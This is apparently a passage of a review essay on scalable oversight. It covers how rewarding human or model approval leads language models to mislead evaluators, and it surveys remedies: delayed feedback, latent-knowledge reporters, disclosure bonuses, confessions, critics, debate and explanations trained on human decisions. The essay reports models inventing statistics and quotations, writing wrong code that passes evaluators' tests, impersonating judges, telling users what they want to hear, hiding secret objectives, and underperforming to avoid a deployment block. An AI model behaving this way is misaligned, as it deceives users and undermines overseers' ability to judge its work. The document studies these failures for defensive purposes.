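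An explanation can change even firm judgements. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when generic text was added.

### Training on approval and testing on people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects human evaluators. They distinguished three rewards: whether the output is correct, whether a person with limited time accepts it, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. They trained models on the automatic score and then measured the other two.

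In the question-answering task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately with each of two reward models. The "task-specific" one had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the "general" one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

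In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. The programs came without a separate explanation, so only the question-answering task tests explanations directly.

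The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 problems for each task and didn't tell evaluators whether an output came from before or after training.

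| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

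Before training, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers badly. It cited irrelevant evidence, or switched partway from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other. After training, it argued consistently for its chosen answer, made up more believable evidence (including statistics), picked passages that seemed to support the answer, and used subtler causal reasoning that made its errors harder to spot. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of figures the model had invented.

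The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the evaluator caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made its code harder to read, and it avoided the kinds of mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

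Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based only on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the problems. The models became more correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the approval-like rewards. But on question answering, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not favor better arguments. On programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better.

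### A failed replication

Some of these results may come from faults in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored the arguments without seeing the story. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. According to GPT-4o, about 86–88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the model had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward models had no way to favour them. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

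They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they went back to shortened stories but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward increased, so those two changes were enough to remove the original pattern.

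Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either. This was true of the evaluators in Wen's study, who had three minutes for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read. But Wen's paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing stories. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the corrected model would mislead people less. In the programming task, the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

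Both experiments are consistent with the second premise being the weak one. A scorer that didn't have the story rewarded convincing arguments, while training with one that did taught the model to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a public example of a model telling people what they want to hear. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a user told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on preferences raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating above 80%. On a shopping benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading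 people with true statements).

### When another model gives the approval

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, with a judge model's approval as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the worked solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, on test problems before training and after 150 steps.

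| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points. The smaller model's accuracy didn't collapse under this reward, but it didn't detectably improve either, so the judge wasn't the only reason that model failed to improve. Within a family of judges, the larger ones accepted fewer wrong answers after training.

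An explanation that exposes an error only helps if the evaluator checks it to the end, and even the best judge in the table missed mistakes that it could easily have checked. In one solution, the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model for approval did improve its accuracy at first. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that and reached 72.6%, surpassing the judge. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, so developers who don't know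 the right answers can't tell when to stop such training.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic, which argued against each solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected it. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. They had to limit the critiques to 150 words, because in early trials the critic learned to win almost every case by writing long critiques.

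Human judges also seem to be more accurate when they hear both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single AI adviser, but rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI advocates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win made judges 4 points more accurate, but training lone advocates did not produce a similar improvement. A lone advocate trained to convince a judge is much like a model rewarded when evaluators approve of its explanations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that weaker AI judges don't correct their judgements through debate as people do.

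How well evaluators recognize good explanations also depends on what they are asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation was valid if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed. When three judge models were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5. Their ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones, scoring between 0.56 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they were asked whether changing the named facts would work, the best judge scored 0.97 and the worst 0.67. A developer who rewarded high ratings on the first question would therefore reward most explanations, whether or not they were valid.

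### Feedback after the consequences

Evaluators could also wait to see what happens before they give their approval. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that immediate feedback is easy to manipulate because it depends on a prediction, and the model's own words influence that prediction. Suppose a user reads an answer $y$ with an explanation $e$ and takes an action $a$, which leads to an outcome $s$ with value $U(s)$. In simplified form, immediate and later feedback measure

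$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid a,y,e)}[U(s)]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(\cdot\mid a)}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what the user expects after reading the explanation, and $p$ is what a separate simulation predicts. A misleading explanation can raise the first value by making $b$ too optimistic. It can still change which action the user takes, but it can't make a bad purchase look good in the simulation. The simulation may contain errors, but the explanation doesn't influence them.

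Liang and colleagues tested this with a shop chatbot that had access to the features of three products, which customers could learn only by asking. During training, a language model played the customers, predicted the outcomes, and gave feedback either immediately or after it had more information about the purchase. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained on later feedback said that none did.

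Two hundred people then used the two chatbots. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and could then return it. A purchase had a value of −1 if it didn't meet the requirement. If it did, its value was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the participant paid. Buying nothing had a value of 0.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on later feedback |
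|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the difference. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside simulated shops. In one deployment, people often revised their ratings after acting on a model's answers, particularly for accuracy and relevance.

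This method suits shopping because the consequences come quickly and are easy to recognise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when the chain of cause and effect is longer. For example, if a story contains a hidden message, an evaluator could live with the consequences for years without connecting them to the story.

### Reporting what the evaluator would believe

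Seeing the consequences also doesn't help if the model can change what the evaluator sees. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out plans whose predicted video people would approve of. The video may look fine even if a plan swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that video, the system presumably has to work out that the tampering will happen, which the evaluator needs to know.

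Developers could therefore train a "reporter", an added part of the system that uses its internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would use situations simple enough for people to label the right answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator puts what the system has worked out into terms people understand.
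- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

If every label is right, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in training and get the same reward. If people mislabel 10 cases in 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a fully accurate direct translator matches only 990. When a stronger system later finds a way to tamper that people wouldn't notice, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's is that it is safe. So even if the second premise holds for every training case, approval could still have trained the model to output what evaluators would believe.

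Christiano and colleagues consider whether better training data would help. Someone who planned the tampering could label it correctly, and a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get those labels wrong. But a reporter that reasons like an extremely thorough person could match the labels and still miss tampering based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the system might learn from its training data faster than people can learn from the assistants. They conclude that developers would also need a way to make training prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, and they find counterexamples to their own proposals for this.

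"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a proposal if it fails in any plausible case, so its method doesn't show which reporter a real model would learn. The report considers it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, because the system already understands the situation and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way for it to answer.

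## Getting the model to reveal what counts against its output

A model rewarded for approval gains nothing by mentioning a flaw that the evaluator would have missed. Christiano's answer was to add a second reward for disclosure. As William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes the proposal, the model picks an action $y$ and an explanation $e$ to maximise

$$r(x,y,e)+I(x,y,e),$$

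where $r$ is the evaluator's score and $I$ measures how informative the explanation is about the action. An action can be anything that the evaluator scores, such as a story.

The reward for a high evaluation conflicts with the reward for disclosing flaws. Suppose an action looks worth 0.9 but is really worth 0.2, and the evaluator will score it correctly if the model discloses the flaw. If the bonus for disclosure is 0.3, the model gets 0.9 for hiding the flaw and 0.5 for disclosing it, so it learns to hide it. If the bonus is 0.8, the model gets 1.0 for disclosing the flaw but only 0.9 for an action that is really worth 0.9 and has no flaw to disclose, so it does best by seeking out flawed actions and disclosing their flaws. A comment on Arbital's page about informed oversight predicts this result, calling such actions "optimized to be info-rich".

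No intermediate bonus for disclosing flaws solves the problem. Let $A$ be what the flawed action appears to be worth, $V$ what it is really worth, and $G$ the value of the best good action. The model does better by disclosing the flaw than by hiding it if the bonus is more than $A-V$, and better by taking the good action than by disclosing a flawed one if the bonus is less than $G-V$. Both can hold only if $G$ is greater than $A$, and in that case the model would have chosen the good action without any bonus. Tying the bonus to how much the disclosure changes the score doesn't help either, because the bonus has to exceed the drop in score to make disclosure worthwhile, and then the model's total reward is higher the worse the action really is.

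A model that searches for flawed actions and explains them might be useful to an auditor, but a developer who wanted it to write good stories would get plagiarised ones with excellent lists of the sources it copied.

### Scoring the action before reading the explanation

In 2017 Saunders proposed a fix in which the evaluator scores the action before reading its explanation, but remembers all earlier explanations. The bonus then rewards only information that the evaluator couldn't have worked out from what they already knew.

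Suppose the model gets a bonus of 0.3 for revealing the flaw in the same flawed action. The first time the action appears, hiding the flaw gives a reward of 0.9 and revealing it gives 1.2, because the explanation comes too late to lower the score. The next time, the evaluator recognises the flaw and scores the action 0.2, and repeating the explanation earns no bonus, so the good action, worth 0.9, gets a higher reward. Any positive bonus makes revealing a flaw better for the model than hiding it. The model also has no incentive to keep a flaw secret for later, because each action is a separate training episode and the model maximises only the reward for the current one.

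The scheme still rewards a flawed action more than a good one the first time, so its success depends heavily on how much the evaluator learns from each confession. If the model names the novel that its story copies, the evaluator can recognise that novel in future, but the model can copy a different one. The evaluator learns more if the model describes the rule it used to disguise the copying, because the evaluator can then look for that rule in any story. Saunders calls explanations that cover a whole class of actions "generalizable". After reading one, the evaluator could watch that class more closely, or examine the model's computation for signs that accompany the deception.

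Saunders expected such explanations to be much harder to learn, since each type earns a high reward only once and may have to be of higher quality. There could also be a period when a model can carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well enough for the evaluator to score it properly, so the model would be misaligned and nobody could tell. The scheme also doesn't help with deceptions that have no generalisable explanation. A message encrypted in a cat picture may be one, since revealing it doesn't make the next one easier to spot. Saunders offered the idea for criticism and reported no experiment.

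### Rewarding a separate confession

A disclosure also can't lower the action's score if the model makes it in a separate report with its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the model answers the user, another message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists each thing the answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

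Suppose an honest confession earns 0.3. The flawed action keeps its 0.9, so the total is 1.2. A good action followed by an honest report that nothing went wrong also earns 1.2. The model therefore gains nothing by looking for flaws to confess, because the 0.3 depends on the report's accuracy and not on how much it reveals. But the model also loses nothing by choosing the flawed action. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

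The model might also learn to fool whoever judges the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be easier. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a program that games them has a 50% chance of getting the reward, so gaming the tests earns more reward on average. In its confession, the model could claim to have solved the problem, which might fool the judge half the time, or it could show exactly how it gamed the tests. The honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a program for every possible fault.

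OpenAI tested this argument by using the same weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences with the required numbers, such as "(12)", even when the sentences had a different number of words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of the failures.

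On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4% also counts cases in which the model behaved well. If the model had broken its instructions in a quarter of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 18% of its violations. OpenAI found that almost all the omissions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. This is good evidence against deliberate lying, but evaluators also need to know about innocent mistakes, and the model can't confess a mistake it doesn't recognise.

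Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training. Little changed when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective rather than that it was unsure. The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to do badly because a score above 50% would stop its deployment. It usually admitted to giving wrong answers but left out why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer every question in the form honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

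Keeping the rewards separate means developers can't use a confession to lower the score of the action it reports. If they cut a flawed action's score from 0.9 to 0.2 because of a confession, confessing would reduce the model's reward by 0.7 and the original conflict would return. They could still use the confession to find a weakness in the judge and fix it before later training, much as Saunders's evaluator learns from earlier explanations. OpenAI considers confessions mainly useful for monitoring and diagnosis. Its experiments were small and measured whether the confessions were accurate, not whether reading them helped people judge the answers.

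Developers can also teach a model to admit things by training it on examples. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, wrote two short dialogues for each of 385 school-level questions, one with a correct answer and one with a false one. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. After training GPT-4.1 on these 770 dialogues, they gave it longer tasks and told it to pursue an objective and keep it confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights although those flights cost far more.

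When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued the secret objectives about as successfully as before. Because each objective was written in the model's instructions, the test doesn't show whether the model would also report a bad tendency it had picked up in training.

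### Using another model as a critic

A critic is a model that points out what is wrong with an output. Its reward doesn't depend on the output scoring well, so it avoids the conflict in Christiano's proposal.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate people's criticisms of summaries. They then asked people to find as many faults as possible in new summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms to choose from. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers recorded the flaw they had planted. The table shows the results for the misleading summaries.

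| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critic helped people find real flaws, though more than half still missed the planted one. People with the critic also made more invalid criticisms, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23 without it, because they made more criticisms overall and about the same share were valid. On summaries that the model itself had written, people with the critic found fault with 78% instead of 54%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had planted flaws in those summaries, so it is hard to tell how far the harsher judgments were deserved.

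The models also seemed to detect flaws that they didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues compared each model's ability to recognize a flawed answer with its ability to write a criticism that showed people the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was closing in larger models.

Imitation limits a critic to faults that people can find. Rewarding a critic for finding real flaws could teach it to find others, but a rater who can't find a bug may also be unable to tell whether a reported one exists. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, addressed this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention, and a reward model learned from their rankings. Critics trained without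 the inserted bugs did far worse.

The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.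 About three in four of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's unedited critiques. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on judgements made with a critic's help would produce a better model.

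### Training the critic against the model

More recent work trains the critic and the model it criticises together. Kenton and colleagues, whose critic kept a judge reliable for longer on maths problems, asked the judge for eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver could no longer rely on the judge missing its mistakes. A solver trained without a critic learned to insert remarks in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop this habit.

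Under this reward, however, the critic also gains when the judge rejects a correct solution. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 90% of the time if the critic concedes, and 60% if it invents a flaw. Conceding then earns the critic 0.1, and inventing a flaw earns it 0.4. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end of training it rarely conceded, regardless of its instructions. Some of its criticisms were about steps the solver really had skipped, and others were quibbles over the wording of the problem.

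False criticism became worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply, although the replies used bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

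They also tried rewarding a critic according to the known correct answers. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but when its task was instead to lead the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or noisy. So a critic can correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the evaluator that it is wrong.

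Results from other teams are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and others in which training with a critic made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false criticisms. They also summarise *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studied critics without training them and found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

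### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. Each model therefore has an incentive to point out what the other leaves out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people.

Suppose the rival exposes the flaw in the action from the earlier example with probability $q$, and the judge then lowers the action's score from 0.9 to 0.2. Hiding the flaw then scores $0.9-0.7q$ on average. The rival may also persuade the judge, with probability $s$, that a good action has the same flaw, so the good action scores $0.9-0.7s$ on average. The good action scores higher if $q$ is greater than $s$, so the case for debate depends on true objections succeeding more often than false ones.

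The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues took existing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long texts, and had professional writers add counter-arguments. Judges had five minutes for each decision and could look at the text. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the supporting quotations and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An earlier study by much the same team, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), had found no benefit from a single round of arguments.

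Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judges see the text. The debaters were language models that could see it, and software marked which of their quotations were exact. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% after questioning a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. Much of the improvement therefore came from hearing from a model that had read the text, and adding a rival contributed about ten points.

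Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and using the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. When the final judge was a language model, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts in debates, but to less accurate ones when a single adviser argued unopposed.

Adding an opposing debater matters less if a lone adviser is bad at defending wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one person. When AIs took the place of those people, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing one adviser. Judges were also better at spotting the truth when the adviser arguing for the wrong answer was an AI rather than a person. Later models are more dangerous as lone advisers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment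 of Controversial Claims*, only 49% of people who started with the right answer still had it after a single AI adviser argued against it.

The most recent human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. It recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, and went from 51% to 49% after talking to a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and ended not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave a final accuracy of 65%. Confidence alone was also informative. Among people who had judged debates, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right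 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

Style can still sway people in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tactics such as jargon, padding and fallacies shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whichever side was right.

Most of the judges in training would be models, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate's effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate, after giving some of them false beliefs about the topic. Copies in the minority abandoned a right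 answer 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. When the seven judges were a mix of models, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time.

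## Rewarding explanations for correct human judgements

Critics and debaters earn their rewards by convincing a judge, even when the judge ends up wrong. If developers already know whether an output is correct, they can instead reward an explanation for leading people to the right verdict. The reward $q$ is the probability that a person who sees the explanation $e$ judges the output correctly:

$$q(e)=\begin{cases}\Pr(\text{accept}\mid e) & \text{if the output is correct,}\\ \Pr(\text{reject}\mid e) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

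Suppose a story copies a novel, so readers should reject it. One explanation praises the story's plot as original, and 80% of people who read that explanation accept the story. Another names the novel, and 30% accept. A reward for approval would be 0.8 for the first explanation and 0.3 for the second, while a reward for correct judgements would be 0.2 and 0.7. If the story were original, the two rewards would be identical, so they differ only when the output is wrong.

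Average approval is $ct+(1-c)f$, where $f$ is the false positive rate. Rewarding correct judgements replaces $f$ with $1-f$, so making wrong outputs more convincing lowers the reward instead of raising it.

The output still needs a separate reward, unless the model is explaining outputs that it didn't write. Without one, a plagiarised story with an explanation that fully admits the plagiarism would earn as much reward as an original story with a good explanation.

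*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines an explanation's value as how much it improves people's decisions compared with having no explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who already had the model's input and prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. Such an explanation can help only because real people overlook information, so its value depends on who reads it. Reanalysing two earlier experiments, they found that explanations had raised people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points at spotting fake hotel reviews, but by at most 1 point at judging whether a product review was positive, a task in which people already used most of the available information.

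### Learning from 21,263 human decisions

In October 2026, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called HD-RL that trains explanations on this kind of reward. Their task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. The method has five steps:

1. They took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each one and wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary, so they knew who had written all 4,520 posts.
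2. For 60% of the posts, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote an explanation. The researchers kept the two that differed most.
3. On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about these 2,712 posts. Each time, they saw a post with one explanation, chose "human" or "AI", and then learned the answer.
4. A simulator learned to predict from a post and an explanation how likely people were to choose each answer.
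5. The simulator's predictions served as the reward for training a new model, the explainer, on another 25% of the posts.

Each explanation follows a fixed template of two to six lines. Every line begins with "Look for", names a kind of phrasing, and may quote an example from the post. The explanation can't state a verdict. Shu and colleagues wanted readers to go back to the post instead of copying the model's answer.

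The explanations from the second step helped very little. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time (61.2% for human posts and 41.2% for AI posts).

To build the simulator, Shu and colleagues ran each post and explanation through Qwen 3.6, a language model with 27 billion parameters, and took its internal representation, a list of 5,120 numbers. They trained five small networks to predict people's choices from that list and averaged the predictions. The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions about posts it hadn't been trained on. A version given only the posts predicted 60.8% correctly, so the explanations seem to affect what people decide.

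Shu and colleagues compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the accuracy of always predicting the majority choice for each pair of post and explanation. But each pair received only about four decisions, and they calculated the majority from the same decisions it was used to predict. With four decisions per pair, the majority would match 69% of them even if people had chosen by coin flip. The true ceiling must therefore be lower than 72.9%, which makes 71.0% on new posts surprisingly high.

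### The reward and the training run

The explainer also started as Qwen 3.6. It saw a post but not the answer, and wrote eight explanations. For each one, the simulator estimated $q$, the probability that a person would judge the post correctly, and the reward was

$$r=\max(1+\log q,\,-5).$$

| Probability of a correct judgement, $q$ | Reward, $r$ |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | −2.00 |

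The floor of −5 matters only when $q$ is below about 0.0025. Raising $q$ from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.56 to the reward, while an equal improvement in accuracy from 0.05 to 0.35 adds 1.95. The logarithm therefore puts most weight on avoiding explanations that mislead nearly everyone.

The logarithm can also favour lower accuracy. Suppose the explainer thinks AI wrote a post and has an 80% chance of being right. If it hints so strongly that 95% of readers choose "AI", 77% of their verdicts will be right on average, and $\log q$ will average −0.64. If a weaker hint leads 80% of readers to choose "AI", only 68% of verdicts will be right, but $\log q$ will average −0.50, a higher reward. The average reward is highest when the share of readers who choose "AI" equals the explainer's chance of being right.

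The training algorithm probably cancels much of this effect. For each post, it takes the rewards of the eight explanations, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. When strong hints point the wrong way, the rewards are low but also widely spread, so the division shrinks the penalty. Shu and colleagues didn't test plain $q$ as the reward, but they suggest that future work should.

Training ran for three passes through the posts. It used a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ and subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each token to keep the explanations short.

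### The randomised test

Shu and colleagues then tested the explanations on 693 new people, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. Each person saw explanations from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6, which had different rewards:

- HD-RL used the simulator of human decisions.
- A second version used a simulator trained on 21,263 decisions that Qwen 3.6 had made in the volunteers' place.
- A third version gave its own verdict after each explanation and earned a reward if the verdict was right.
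- A fourth learned from AI preferences, in which Qwen 3.6 picked the better of two explanations.

The table shows people's accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| Source of the reward | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Simulated decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
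| AI preferences | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

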